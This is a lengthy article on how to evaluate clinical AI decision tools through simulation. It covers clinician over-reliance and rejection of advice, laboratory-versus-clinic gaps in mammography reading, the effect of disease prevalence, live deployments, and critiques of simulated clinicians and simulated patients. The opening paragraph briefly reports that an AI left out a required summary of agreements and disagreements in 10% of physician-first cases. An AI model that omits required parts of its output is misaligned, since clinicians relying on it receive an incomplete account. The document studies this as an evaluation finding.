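A simulation can also show that steps happen in a harmful order, such as when the AI receives the physician's opinion too early. Everett and colleagues found this problem by comparing transcripts of cases where the physician went first with those where the AI did. The transcripts also showed that in 10% of the physician-first cases, the AI left out the summary of agreements and disagreements it was supposed to include. Neither problem would have appeared in a test of the AI's accuracy on the same written cases.

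Clinicians' tendency to reject good advice gets less attention than over-reliance, but it can lead them to miss as many correct diagnoses. In the CORA experiment, when the system was right and physicians had started with a wrong answer, they adopted the correct one in 77% of cases if a citation seemed to support it and in 34% if none did. Better citations might have prevented some of the remaining mistakes.

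*Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* found a similar loss when clinicians diagnosed ear images before and after seeing AI advice. They initially disagreed with the AI in 499 of 1,300 assessments and rejected its advice in 104 of those. Only 33 of the 104 final diagnoses were correct, although the AI was not necessarily right in the other 71. Specialist professors rejected the advice more often than residents did, but were right in only 42% of those cases.

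Overall, the clinicians corrected 384 initial mistakes and changed 46 correct diagnoses to wrong ones. In 33 of those 46, the AI had agreed with the correct first diagnosis, so wrong advice could not have caused the change.

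## How far simulated results hold in real practice

Doctors in the mock intensive care ward said they would stop 83% of unsafe doses, and physicians using the mock inbox missed about two-thirds of the errors. A hospital could interpret such results in three ways. The strongest interpretation is that the rates carry over, so its own doctors will also stop about 83% of unsafe doses. A weaker one is that the ranking carries over, so the doctors or screen designs that did best in the test will also do best in care, even if the rates differ. The weakest is that only the direction of an effect carries over, so a tool that reduces errors in the test will also reduce them in care, but by an unknown amount.

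Researchers can't check these claims by planting dangerous advice in live care. The best direct evidence comes from mammography, where radiologists record every reading and cancer registries later show which women had cancer. This research compares radiologists' work in a test with their work in the clinic, though most of it did not involve AI.

### The same radiologists in the clinic and in the laboratory

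Gur, Bandos and colleagues (2008), in *The "laboratory" effect*, had nine experienced radiologists reread mammograms they had previously read in the clinic, mixed with others that none of them had seen. Both groups of images contained a higher proportion of cancers than ordinary screening does. The researchers compared the radiologists' decisions to recall women for further tests with the original clinical decisions. Even for the same images, the radiologists performed significantly better on average in the clinic than in the laboratory, and they also differed less from one another in the clinic.

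If radiologists do worse in a laboratory than in practice, a reader study will make AI look better by comparison than it should, because an algorithm gives the same output wherever it runs. *ESR Essentials*, European guidance on AI in breast imaging, describes a review with results consistent with this effect. In reader studies of ordinary mammograms, AI had a pooled AUC of 0.87 and radiologists 0.81. When researchers instead compared AI with the readings radiologists had made during real screening, the two performed about equally well.

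In *Correlation Between Screening Mammography Interpretive Performance on a Test Set*, Miglioretti, Ichikawa and colleagues (2017) gave each of 83 US radiologists one of four sets of 109 mammograms, and 48 of the radiologists read a fifth set about two years later. They then used records of 373,058 screenings to measure how the same radiologists had performed in ordinary practice. Average sensitivity was 69% on the test and 87% in practice, and average specificity was 74% and 91%.

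Much of that gap probably reflects harder cases in the test sets. On the same mammograms, with cancer diagnosis as the reference standard, sensitivity was 72% to 83% in the test and 73% to 83% in the clinic. Specificity was higher in the test, at 62% to 69%, than in the clinic, at 47% to 62%. The clinical figure is so far below the usual 91% that the sets evidently contained an unusual number of healthy women whom the clinics had recalled. Because the first reading of those cases was wrong, a second would tend to look better in any setting. Other radiologists had done 80% of the original readings, so this part of the study did not compare radiologists with themselves, whereas Gur and colleagues mostly did.

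BaoLin Soh and colleagues reached a more favorable conclusion in 2013. Ten radiologists read 200 mammograms under test conditions, and their agreement with the actual clinical reports was 0.69 to 0.73, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. This was almost as high as the 0.77 agreement between expert readers' own repeat readings of one set under identical test conditions. Agreement with the clinical reports was lowest when the test left out the women's earlier mammograms, which radiologists normally use for comparison. Sensitivity may still have been higher in the test than in the clinic.

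These findings conflict less than they seem to, because Gur and colleagues tested whether average performance was equal, while Soh and colleagues mainly tested whether the readings agreed. Radiologists can become more cautious in a test, which changes their sensitivity and specificity, but still consider the same mammograms the most suspicious.

#### Whether the best readers stay the best

Miglioretti and colleagues also calculated whether radiologists who did better than others on the test also did better in practice. For the sets with 15 cancers that were mostly hard to detect, the rank correlation was 0.46 for sensitivity and 0.24 for specificity. For the sets with 30 cancers, the correlations were close to zero. A correlation of 0.46 means roughly that, of two radiologists picked at random, the one with higher sensitivity on the test would also have higher sensitivity in practice about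 two times in three.

Earlier studies of 20 to 39 radiologists found correlations of similar size, but for different measures. Rutter and Taplin found a correlation for specificity but not for sensitivity, while a second study by Soh's group found the reverse.

Chance alone could account for a good deal of this. The radiologists whose clinical sensitivity Miglioretti and colleagues could estimate for the first four sets had read an average of 26 cancers each over three years. With so few, luck moves a radiologist's measured sensitivity by a standard error of about 6.6 percentage points. With 15 cancers in a test, the figure is about 11 points. Suppose that radiologists' true sensitivities have a standard deviation of 6 points and that everyone is exactly as good in the test as in the clinic. The expected correlation is then

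6² ÷ √[(6² + 6.6²) × (6² + 11²)] ≈ 0.32.

So the correlation could be about 0.3 even if skill carries over perfectly. But a correlation that low still means a hospital should not use one short test to decide which radiologists it can trust with a tool.

This kind of luck does not explain why the sets with more cancers did worse, since more cancers should make the scores more reliable. Miglioretti and colleagues suggest that obvious cancers do not separate good readers from poor ones, but they say it is less clear why the number of cancers should matter. The number may not matter, and the apparent advantage of sets with fewer cancers could easily be due to which radiologists took which test. Only 26 radiologists contributed to the sensitivity figures for the two sets with 30 cancers, which gave correlations of 0.38 and −0.51.

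### What prevalence does to readers and to alerts

Most test sets contain a high share of disease, which saves researchers from needing thousands of cases to find a few cancers but affects how willing radiologists are to call a scan abnormal. Miglioretti and colleagues describe an experiment in which Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added 100 cancer cases to routine screening, slowly enough to keep prevalence at 1%. Six radiologists missed 30% of these cancers in the clinic but only 12% when they read the same cases in a test set that was half cancers.

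Prevalence may not change readers' underlying ability to tell disease from health. In another experiment that Miglioretti and colleagues cite, 14 radiologists read chest images at five levels of prevalence, and their AUC did not change. Prevalence probably shifts the threshold for calling something cancer, so a reader who keeps finding cancers starts to treat doubtful shadows as cancers too.

A Swedish experiment shows how such a shift can distort a test of AI. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024), three breast radiologists read mammograms of 758 women, half of whom received a cancer diagnosis within two years. They read in pairs and discussed any mammogram that either reader had flagged, as in Swedish screening. They read the mammograms first without AI and then, after a six-week washout, with it. The researchers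 also had the decisions from the original screening.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Original screening, without AI | 61% | 98% |
| Test, without AI | 81% | 67% |
| Test, with AI | 75% | 86% |
| AI alone | 69% | 96% |

Al-Bazzaz and colleagues believe the readers gradually noticed how much cancer there was and unconsciously lowered their threshold, although nobody had told them the proportion. Some specificity may also have been lost because the test readers did not have the women's earlier mammograms or medical information.

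At face value, the test shows that AI makes radiologists miss more cancers and raise far fewer false alarms. Neither effect would be likely in ordinary screening. The original readers already had a specificity of 98%, so the AI could not have raised it by 19 points, and the AI was more sensitive than they were. The AI's threshold had been set to match ordinary screening, and in the test it pulled the readers back toward that level, so its apparent effect was largely a correction of a distortion that the test itself had created.

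The direction of an effect can also differ between simulation and practice. It is most likely to hold when the artificial conditions affect readings with and without the tool equally, and least likely when those conditions change the tool's effect. Researchers who cannot avoid a high prevalence of disease can at least check whether unaided readers' sensitivity and specificity resemble those in the clinic. If they don't, the tool's measured benefit is hard to interpret.

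Prevalence also changes what an alert means. Here are the results for 10,000 patients and a model with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity:

| | Test set, 20% prevalence | Clinic, 0.5% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 2,000 | 50 |
| Correct alerts | 1,800 | 45 |
| False alerts | 800 | 995 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 69% | 4% |

A clinician who accepts every alert would be right more than two-thirds of the time in the test, but only about one time in 23 in the clinic. Alert fatigue may then lead clinicians to dismiss even correct alerts. So clinicians could reject few correct alerts in a test at 20% prevalence and still ignore the tool in practice.

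### Other reasons why people behave differently in a test

Participants know that their decisions are being recorded, so they may check advice more carefully than usual, which would make over-reliance look rarer than it is. But they also know that a mistake will not hurt anyone, and that a needless recall will not frighten a woman or add to a colleague's workload, so they may take less care or call more scans abnormal. Gur and colleagues found better performance in the clinic, which fits the idea that real consequences improve concentration, although the experiment could not isolate that cause.

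Novelty can also shift results in either direction, because a new tool may attract extra scrutiny or extra enthusiasm, and both can fade. Within two years, the radiologists in the lung-clot study described earlier became much less likely to reject a flagged clot, so a rejection rate measured before launch would soon have been out of date.

Most tests are probably too optimistic because they leave out interruptions. In the Nairobi clinics discussed below, staff can see up to six patients an hour, with very different problems and often no specialist to consult. A volunteer with an hour for six written cases has much more time to notice that a recommendation is odd.

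Because these influences can raise or lower the simulated rate and vary from one test to another, no standard correction can turn it into a clinical rate. A hospital can estimate their combined effect for its own staff by copying Gur and colleagues' design. It would include some cases that the participants read in routine work long enough ago to have forgotten them, and compare their original decisions with their new ones.

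### Forecasts compared with live use

#### Older computer-aided mammography

Computer-aided detection, software that marks suspicious areas on a mammogram for the radiologist to review, has the longest history of forecasts and results. The FDA approved it in 1998. *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* (Ciatto, Rosselli Del Turco and colleagues, 2003) reports a laboratory test that mixed 89 negative mammograms with 31 from women whose cancers had appeared within two years of a screening reported as clear. Nineteen radiologists read the set first without the software and then with it. They identified the cancer in 32.2% of readings without the software and 42.1% with it.

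Computer-aided detection did not produce a comparable gain in live use. NIH's *Computer-Aided Detection Reduces the Accuracy of Mammograms* (2007) describes a study by Joshua Fenton and colleagues of 429,345 mammograms at 43 US facilities, seven of which adopted the software between 1998 and 2002. With the software, 32% more women were recalled for tests and 20% more had a biopsy, but there was no clear effect on the early detection of cancer. NEJM Clinician reports that specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2% and the share of positive readings that were correct fell from 4.1% to 3.2%.

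*Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) addresses the possible objection that the radiologists were still learning to use an early product. It covers 625,625 digital mammograms from 2003 to 2009. Sensitivity was 85.3% with the software and 87.3% without it, specificity was about 91.5% either way, and radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 women in both groups. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with the software made no difference. Among the 107 radiologists who worked both with and without the software, sensitivity was 83.3% with it and 89.6% without it. Lehman and colleagues advise caution about this result because it comes from a subgroup. Use of the software was also not randomly assigned.

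They blame the failed forecasts partly on early laboratory studies that measured whether the software could mark cancers on selected mammograms. In practice, a radiologist also has to dismiss the false marks, which is the hardest part of the work. On the most optimistic assumptions, the software would help find one extra cancer per 1,000 women and make 2,000 to 4,000 false marks. Ciatto and colleagues rightly tested radiologists and software together, but their case mix was unrealistic. At the same two to four marks per woman, a radiologist reading their Italian set would have dismissed only about 80 to 160 false marks for each extra cancer found, less than a twentieth as many.

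Lehman and colleagues cite two other reader studies that were better warnings. A large study of digital mammograms found no effect of the software on radiologists' readings. In the other, radiologists were less likely to call a visible lesion abnormal if the software had not marked it. By then, the software had already spread. Medicare, the US insurance program mainly for older people, raised its payments for computer-aided readings in 2002, and by 2008 radiologists used the software for 74% of its patients' screening mammograms.

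#### Eye screening in Thailand

Google's system for detecting diabetic retinopathy, a cause of blindness in people with diabetes, failed in a different way. Thailand has about 4.5 million people with diabetes and 200 retinal specialists. Nurses used to photograph patients' eyes and wait up to ten weeks for a specialist's opinion, while the AI could in principle answer in ten minutes. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) had earlier compared the algorithm with human graders on 25,326 stored Thai images, all good enough to grade.

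For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues then observed and interviewed nurses in 11 Thai clinics that used the system. The software rejected more than a fifth of the images for poor quality, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. Patients with rejected images had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, even if the nurse thought their eyes looked healthy. Slow internet connections added delays, and one nurse said her clinic had screened only ten patients in two hours.

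The system was about as accurate in practice as forecast. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) followed 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary care sites. For sight-threatening retinopathy, the system had a sensitivity of 91.4% and a specificity of 95.4%. The specialists who checked its work had a sensitivity of 84.8% and almost the same specificity.

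A test that contained only gradable images could not have shown how often the system would give no result. Having clinicians review those images on a screen would not have revealed this either, because the problem began when the nurse took the photograph. A useful simulation would have had nurses photograph volunteers in their own clinics, with the usual lighting, internet connection and queue. The workflow to simulate starts with data collection, which may be several steps before anyone sees the AI's output.

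#### Mammography with AI in Sweden

AI-supported reading in the Swedish mammography trial had much better results than the older software. The AI sent each mammogram to one or two radiologists, depending on risk, and marked suspicious areas for them. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the final comparison in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, which covers 105,934 women randomly assigned to AI-supported reading or to the standard reading by two radiologists. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

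The trial shows that AI support can raise sensitivity in live screening without lowering specificity. This is close to what the figures for AI alone in the experiment by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues would suggest, but the opposite of what the readers in that experiment appeared to show. The two studies used different software and workflows, so the trial does not prove that the reader study found the wrong direction of effect.

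Researchers had also made forecasts from stored mammograms, without clinicians taking part. Ridley's *AI software can cut screening mammography workload* describes one by Karin Dembrower and colleagues, who calculated from the records of more than 7,000 women that AI could cut radiologists' screening workload by more than half. They also found that it might catch more interval cancers, which are discovered between screenings because radiologists missed them or because they grew later. In the MASAI trial, the number of readings fell by 44% and radiologists detected 29% more cancers, according to Applied Radiology's *MASAI Trial Demonstrates AI-Assisted Mammography Screening Increases Cancer Detection, Decreases Radiologist Workload*. The workload forecast was therefore fairly good, though the software and the rules for using it may have differed.

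Forecasts for interval cancers were less reliable. In *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway*, 40% of interval cancers had received the AI's highest risk score at the previous screening. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that the Swedish trial's software correctly classifies about half of interval cancers. The trial's reduction in interval cancers was smaller than these shares might have suggested, at 12% (1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it). The confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the reduction may be larger than 12% or may not exist, but a reduction of 40% or 50% looks unlikely.

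The gap arises because a high score is not a diagnosis. In the Norwegian data, about 9% of the women without cancer also had the highest score. Interim figures in *Augmentation or erosion?* show that radiologists in the Swedish trial recalled only about 2% of all women. If scores in Sweden were similar, radiologists must have dismissed most of the highest scores, and some of the women they did not recall will have had a cancer too faint to justify a recall. Retrospective calculations count these as cancers the AI could catch. A simulated test with radiologists would have given a better estimate, provided the prevalence of cancer in the test did not make them too eager to recall.

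### Whether better notes mean healthier patients

Many simulated tests end with experts grading what a clinician wrote, on the assumption that a better diagnosis and plan will help the patient. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in an unusually large study at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, Kenya. They compared 39,849 visits, some with and some without AI Consult, a tool based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. It reads a clinician's notes during the consultation and shows a green, yellow or red signal, with advice if it finds a problem. Diagnostic errors were 16% less common with the tool and treatment errors 13% less common, according to 2 Minute Medicine.

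Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) followed this with a randomized trial in 16 of the network's clinics, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool. Clinical officers have a three-year diploma and treat patients without a doctor present. An expert panel reviewed 2,000 of the consultations. With the tool, the odds of an appropriate diagnosis were 74% higher and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 71% higher.

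Patients did not clearly benefit. Treatment failed within 14 days, for example because symptoms persisted or the patient died, in 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ranged from 45% lower to 8% higher. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes the 23% as a decrease in failures that was not statistically significant, although it is an adjusted estimate and the unadjusted rate was slightly higher with the tool.

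Failures were so rare that a worthwhile benefit would have been hard to see. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told the broadcaster that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference, roughly 14 times as many as took part. The results make a large benefit unlikely but don't rule out a small one.

The clinicians also left much of the tool's advice unused. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 92% of them. The clinicians followed it fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. A simulated test might have shown this, which an accuracy test of the tool would not, though people may follow advice more closely when they know they are being watched.

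A less comfortable explanation for better notes without healthier patients is that the notes improved more than the care did. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) investigated this in two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. Community health workers examined real patients, wrote a plan, received a language model's feedback and revised the plan. Neither version of the plan affected care. A physician then independently examined and treated each patient, and later rated both plans without knowing which was which. The physician's own examination of each patient gave this simulated test a reference standard that few such tests can match.

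The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients after the feedback and overwhelmingly said it was helpful. Academic physicians who read a sample of the notes also preferred the revised plans, but the physicians who had met the patients saw little or no improvement. The feedback led health workers to drop malaria tests that would have been negative, but also to add tests for urinary infections and anemia that came back negative, without a significant increase in the illnesses detected.

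The language model made an average of 3.75 recommendations per patient, and the health workers followed about a third of them. They were barely better than chance at choosing the ones that would bring their plan closer to the physician's. Someone who reads only the notes can judge whether the plan fits the recorded symptoms, but cannot identify a symptom the health worker never asked about. The model can't either, so it can make a plan more consistent with an incomplete history.

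The same could be true of part of the improvement in Nairobi, where the panel also graded written records. But the tools, staff and clinics differ, and the Nairobi clinicians could act on the advice by asking another question or examining the patient again. Vyonne Njeri, one of the clinical officers, told Michigan Public that an alert about a baby's fast heartbeat made her listen to his heart, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect.

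Researchers who simulate a consultation can partly avoid this problem by using actors. The actor's script records everything that is wrong with the patient, including what nobody asks about, so the researchers can score the plan against the script as well as the notes. Short written cases do not offer this protection because they list the relevant symptoms.

### Rare harms and slow changes

A test in which nothing goes wrong still leaves some risk, and there is a simple way to calculate how much. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still produce such a clean result 5% of the time satisfies

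(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

By the rule of three, if *n* readings produce no failures, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. If 20 clinicians each read 60 cases and none of the 1,200 readings leads to a dangerous decision, the true rate could still be as high as one in 400. To rule out a rate above one in 10,000, researchers would need 30,000 readings without a failure.

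Even one in 400 is optimistic, because the readings are not independent. If decisions by the same clinician have a correlation of 0.2, as in the earlier example, and each clinician completes 60 readings, the design effect is 12.8. The 1,200 readings are then equivalent to about 94 independent ones, and the possible failure rate rises to about 3%. The rule also assumes that the trials resemble future practice. Testing thousands of easy cases reveals little about a harm that occurs only when the software freezes or two patients have the same name.

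Live trials have the same limit. Independent reviewers attributed none of the serious adverse events in the Nairobi trial to the tool. But with 4,693 patients in the group that had it, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 1,560 by the rule of three, before adjusting for patients who shared a clinician. Over as many visits as Korom and colleagues studied, that rate would mean about 25 patients with serious harm. Agweyu and colleagues also warn that their trial was too small to establish safety against rare harms. Hospitals therefore need to keep looking for these harms after launch, even if earlier tests went well.

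An afternoon's simulation cannot detect effects that take longer to appear. Agweyu and colleagues note that 14 days may have been too short to show later benefits, and that long reliance on automated reasoning could erode clinicians' own skills. A simulation also tests only one version of a model, which the supplier may replace within months.

Repeated simulations can still help a hospital detect whether its clinicians lose skill after they start using an AI tool. Before launch, the hospital would record how well they read a set of cases without the tool. It would then test the same clinicians every year, again without the tool, on new cases of similar difficulty. Comparing them with colleagues who had not used the tool would help show whether lower scores came from lost skill or harder cases, but such colleagues may be difficult to find once the whole hospital has adopted it.

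## Replacing the clinicians with simulated ones

When a developer updates a model or redesigns its screen, earlier test results may no longer apply, and repeating the test takes more of clinicians' time. At the $10 per reading that radiologists received in the chest X-ray experiment, 480,000 decisions would cost $4.8 million. A program that stands in for the clinicians can make that many decisions for almost nothing, so a developer could compare dozens of designs before recruiting anyone. These comparisons are only useful if the program responds to advice much as clinicians would.

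Researchers simulate different parts of the clinical setting. A simulated clinician receives the model's advice and accepts, changes or rejects it. A simulated patient answers questions and supplies test results. A simulated hospital has a limited number of beds, staff and machines, so a decision about one patient can delay another. Each simulation needs separate evidence that it is realistic. In the Spanish primary care experiment, for example, language models played the patients but the physicians were real, so the researchers did not have to guess how physicians would react to the AI.

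### SimClinician and its preset probabilities

*SimClinician* (Cenacchi, Cao and Richards, 2025) describes a platform that uses 276 recorded clinical interviews to test AI that assesses mental health. The AI rates each person's depression from 0 to 4 and post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) from 0 to 2. A dashboard shows the ratings beside the transcript, an analysis of the voice, and an animated face that copies the person's expressions without revealing who they are. A psychologist using the dashboard can confirm the AI's ratings, override them by one step up or down, or defer the decision.

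In the simulation, a program chooses instead of a psychologist:

1. It combines the ratings into a risk score, 100 × (0.6 × depression ÷ 4 + 0.4 × PTSD ÷ 2).
2. It gives "confirm" a weight of 0.7 if the risk reaches the higher of two thresholds, 0.5 if it reaches only the lower one, and 0.2 otherwise.
3. It gives "override upward" a preset weight if the AI's ratings are in the middle of the scale, and "override downward" a preset weight if they are at the bottom.
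4. It adds some random noise, converts the weights into probabilities and draws an action.
5. If it has drawn an override whose probability is below a "friction" setting, it changes the override to a confirmation.

The preset weights come from one of three policies. "Safety" favors higher ratings, "parsimony" favors lower ones, and "deferral" favors getting more information. Cenacchi and colleagues ran each policy with and without friction, with two ways of displaying the risk, with and without explanations, and with short and long time limits. They simulated 10,000 cases for each of the 48 combinations, which gives the total of 480,000.

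The main result is that adding friction, which represents an extra click psychologists must make to override the AI, raised acceptance of the AI's ratings by 22.9 percentage points. The paper describes the click as a guardrail that improves safety while leaving experts free to disagree.

#### Why acceptance had to rise

The fifth step guarantees the direction of this result. With friction on,

acceptance = probability of confirming + probabilities of all overrides that fall below the friction setting.

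Probabilities cannot be negative, so friction can only raise acceptance or leave it unchanged. The size of the increase depends on the weights and friction setting the researchers chose.

Suppose the AI rates someone 1 for depression and 0 for PTSD. The risk score is 15, which we assume is below both thresholds, so "confirm" has a weight of 0.2. If we invent a weight of 0.1 for "override downward" and ignore the noise, the program confirms two-thirds of the time and overrides one-third of the time.

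| Friction setting | Overrides changed to confirmations | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 67% |
| 0.30 | None | 67% |
| 0.35 | All | 100% |

A small change in the setting takes this case from no effect to complete agreement. Noise would make the jump more gradual, but the calculation would still contain no information about how psychologists react to an extra click. The 22.9-point figure results from the chosen settings, and different ones could have produced 5 points or 40.

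A real click might also raise acceptance. Cenacchi and colleagues cite health record prompts that reduced inappropriate prescribing by making doctors justify exceptions. But psychologists might equally learn to click without thinking, and the simulation cannot show which is more likely.

Higher acceptance also does not mean greater safety. The program chooses its action from the AI's ratings without checking them against the person's actual condition, so it treats a correct rating and an equally severe but mistaken one the same way. If friction makes it accept more correct ratings, it will also accept more wrong ones. The doctors in the sepsis simulation, by contrast, stopped far more unsafe advice than safe advice.

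The paper emphasizes that friction reduced unnecessary upward overrides, which could send people to specialists they don't need. But those overrides fell by only 2 to 3 points under two of the policies and hardly at all under parsimony, so nearly all of the 22.9-point change must have come from fewer downward overrides or deferrals. If real psychologists reacted to friction this way, more people would keep a rating that their psychologist considered too high. However, some of the lost overrides would have made no difference, because the published rule allows a downward override even when both ratings are already zero.

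#### What the other figures measure

Cenacchi and colleagues also report that 95% of decisions took less than about 139 milliseconds, and conclude that the extra click takes clinicians almost no effort. But nobody can read a transcript in 139 milliseconds, so the figure measures the software's speed and leaves out the time a psychologist would spend hesitating over the click.

The results also look more precise than they are. For each combination, the program ran 10,000 cases using 276 interviews, so it used each interview about 36 times. More runs give a better estimate of the program's average, but they add no new patients and no information about psychologists. The published rule has no term for the display format, the explanations or the time limit, so it gives no reason to expect them to affect the choice.

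Cenacchi and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated psychologists are deliberately simple and that readers could mistake simulated gains for clinical ones. They recommend running a small pilot with clinicians and then adjusting the program to match what those clinicians did. An earlier project had fitted its virtual clinicians to real decisions.

### Virtual clinicians fitted to real decisions

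Gao, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Rigorous and Cost-effective Clinical Trials for Artificial Intelligence Models*, collected 7,500 diagnoses from 125 clinicians at 14 medical centers in China. The clinicians decided whether patients had sepsis, working without AI, with one of four AI models, or with a program that gave random answers. Each made a preliminary diagnosis and then a final one after seeing more test results.

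These experiments took place in a simulated workflow, although the paper calls them randomized clinical trials. The cases came from MIMIC, a research database of past patients' hospital records, so no patient's care depended on the answers. A program that copied these clinicians perfectly would still behave like clinicians in a test, with all the differences from routine care that the mammography studies found.

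Gao and colleagues used the first 6,000 diagnoses to build VC-MedAI, a program that predicts what a given clinician will decide, how long they will take and which results they will open. Its inputs include the clinician's age, department and experience, the AI model's accuracy and prediction, whether the clinician knew anything about the model, and the patient's records. A second program generates virtual clinicians with a realistic mix of ages, positions and departments.

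The researchers then collected another 1,500 diagnoses from clinicians using a new AI model and compared them with VC-MedAI's predictions. The AUC was 0.81 for preliminary diagnoses and 0.82 for final ones. These AUCs measure how well VC-MedAI predicts the clinicians' diagnoses, not how well it predicts disease.

The virtual clinicians' average accuracy was within 3% of the real clinicians' accuracy. The gap was larger for some small groups, such as orthopedics, where it was 33%. Real clinicians took 1.9 minutes on average to make a preliminary diagnosis, and the predicted times were off by half a minute on average, even though the researchers counted any prediction within 20% of the real time as correct. With the new AI model, real clinicians recognized sepsis about four minutes later than clinicians without AI, and the virtual clinicians showed almost the same delay.

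This is much better evidence than SimClinician offers, because the clinicians could have proved the program wrong. But the test was easier than it sounds, because one of its two groups of patients had also been in the first 6,000 diagnoses, so the program had already learned from clinicians' verdicts on those patients. The same 125 clinicians also appear to have supplied both sets of diagnoses. Results for the other group of patients, with clinicians who were new to the program, would be a fairer measure.

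Gao and colleagues also had virtual clinicians repeat the entire experiment. The repeat took 4.83 hours and produced results similar to the real ones. This comparison is less informative because they had built the program from four-fifths of the real results.

#### How little the patient mattered

A version of VC-MedAI that received no patient data did almost as well, with AUCs of 0.79 and 0.82. It could use only the clinician's characteristics and the AI's details and output. One explanation is that the output of an accurate AI already summarizes the patient's condition. If so, the program may do well when the AI is right but have little basis for predicting when a clinician will notice that the AI is wrong.

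The paper compares real and virtual clinicians in 35 ways, including by sex, department and whether the patient had sepsis, but none of the comparisons separates cases where the AI's advice was right from cases where it was wrong. A hospital therefore cannot tell whether VC-MedAI predicts over-reliance, and checking for over-reliance is often the main reason for running a simulated test. Gao and colleagues suggest that the version without patient data could be used for other diseases, but they tested it only on sepsis.

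The real diagnoses also show how hard it would be to write a convincing simulated clinician from theory alone. When clinicians received random answers without knowing they were random, their AUC rose from 64.45% to 67.82%. Gao and colleagues suspect that disagreeing with the program made the clinicians more careful. Few programmers would have thought to include this effect. A hospital that only compared clinicians working with and without AI could have mistaken it for a benefit of the model's advice.

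### What a simulated clinician has to predict

A program can match clinicians' average behavior and still be useless for a safety test. Suppose 10% of a model's advice is wrong, and real clinicians accept 80% of its right advice and 40% of its wrong advice. They accept 76% of all advice (0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 40%). A program that accepts 76% of right and wrong advice alike matches that overall rate but accepts almost twice as much wrong advice as the clinicians.

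To help choose between two screen designs, the program must also predict how clinicians' behavior will change with the design. Neither project has tested this. SimClinician varies the interface, but nobody has fitted it to clinicians. Gao and colleagues fitted VC-MedAI to clinicians but tested it on a new AI model, not on a new interface.

A suitable test would be fairly simple to run. Researchers would fit the program to decisions clinicians made with some designs, then publish its predictions for a design not used in the fitting. New clinicians would use that design on new patients, with errors planted in some of the advice. The program should also have to beat a crude forecast, such as assuming that clinicians will accept wrong advice as often as they did with the previous design, because otherwise the developer could just use the crude forecast.

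### Simulations in which the model acts by itself

Some simulations contain no user, real or simulated. *A clinical environment simulator for dynamic AI evaluation* (Luo, Kim and colleagues, March 2026) proposes testing language models in a digital hospital where every decision affects what happens next. A "hospital engine" would track beds, equipment and staff workloads, while a "patient engine" would simulate how each disease progresses and responds to treatment. The model would have to work through a realistic electronic health record.

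The simulator could test abilities that a set of separate cases cannot. A patient could get worse if the model orders a test too late, and ordering too many tests for one patient might leave no capacity for others. Researchers could also stage several emergencies at once or make a computer system fail. The model's score would depend on both the patients' health and how well the hospital ran.

As described, this proposal would test a model that makes decisions, not a clinician who uses one. The hospital engine could still be useful in tests with clinicians, for example to simulate the queue of scans that the lung-clot tool reorders. The patient engine would be harder to get right because it has to estimate what would have happened after treatments that a real patient never received. For a disease such as sepsis, where nobody knows the best dose for an individual, errors in those estimates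 would carry over into the model's score.

#### Microsoft's diagnostic system

Microsoft has run a large test with simulated patients. Its system, MAI-DxO, chooses which questions to ask and which tests to order before making a diagnosis. *Science* published the study on October 22, 2026, according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026).

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, explains how the simulation works. The researchers converted 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into interactive ones. Each begins with two or three sentences about the patient. A language model called the Gatekeeper has the full case file and reveals a finding only when the doctor or AI asks for it. Another language model grades the final diagnosis, and its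 grades agreed well with physicians' grades.

The published cases did not include results for every test that someone might order. At first the Gatekeeper replied that the missing results were unavailable, but this showed which lines of inquiry were unpromising. Nori and colleagues therefore had it invent results consistent with the rest of the case. Physicians reviewed 508 of its responses, real and invented, and flagged eight as possible problems, but decided that none had revealed the diagnosis. The invented results may still make the cases too consistent, since a real test can give a misleading result that doesn't fit the disease.

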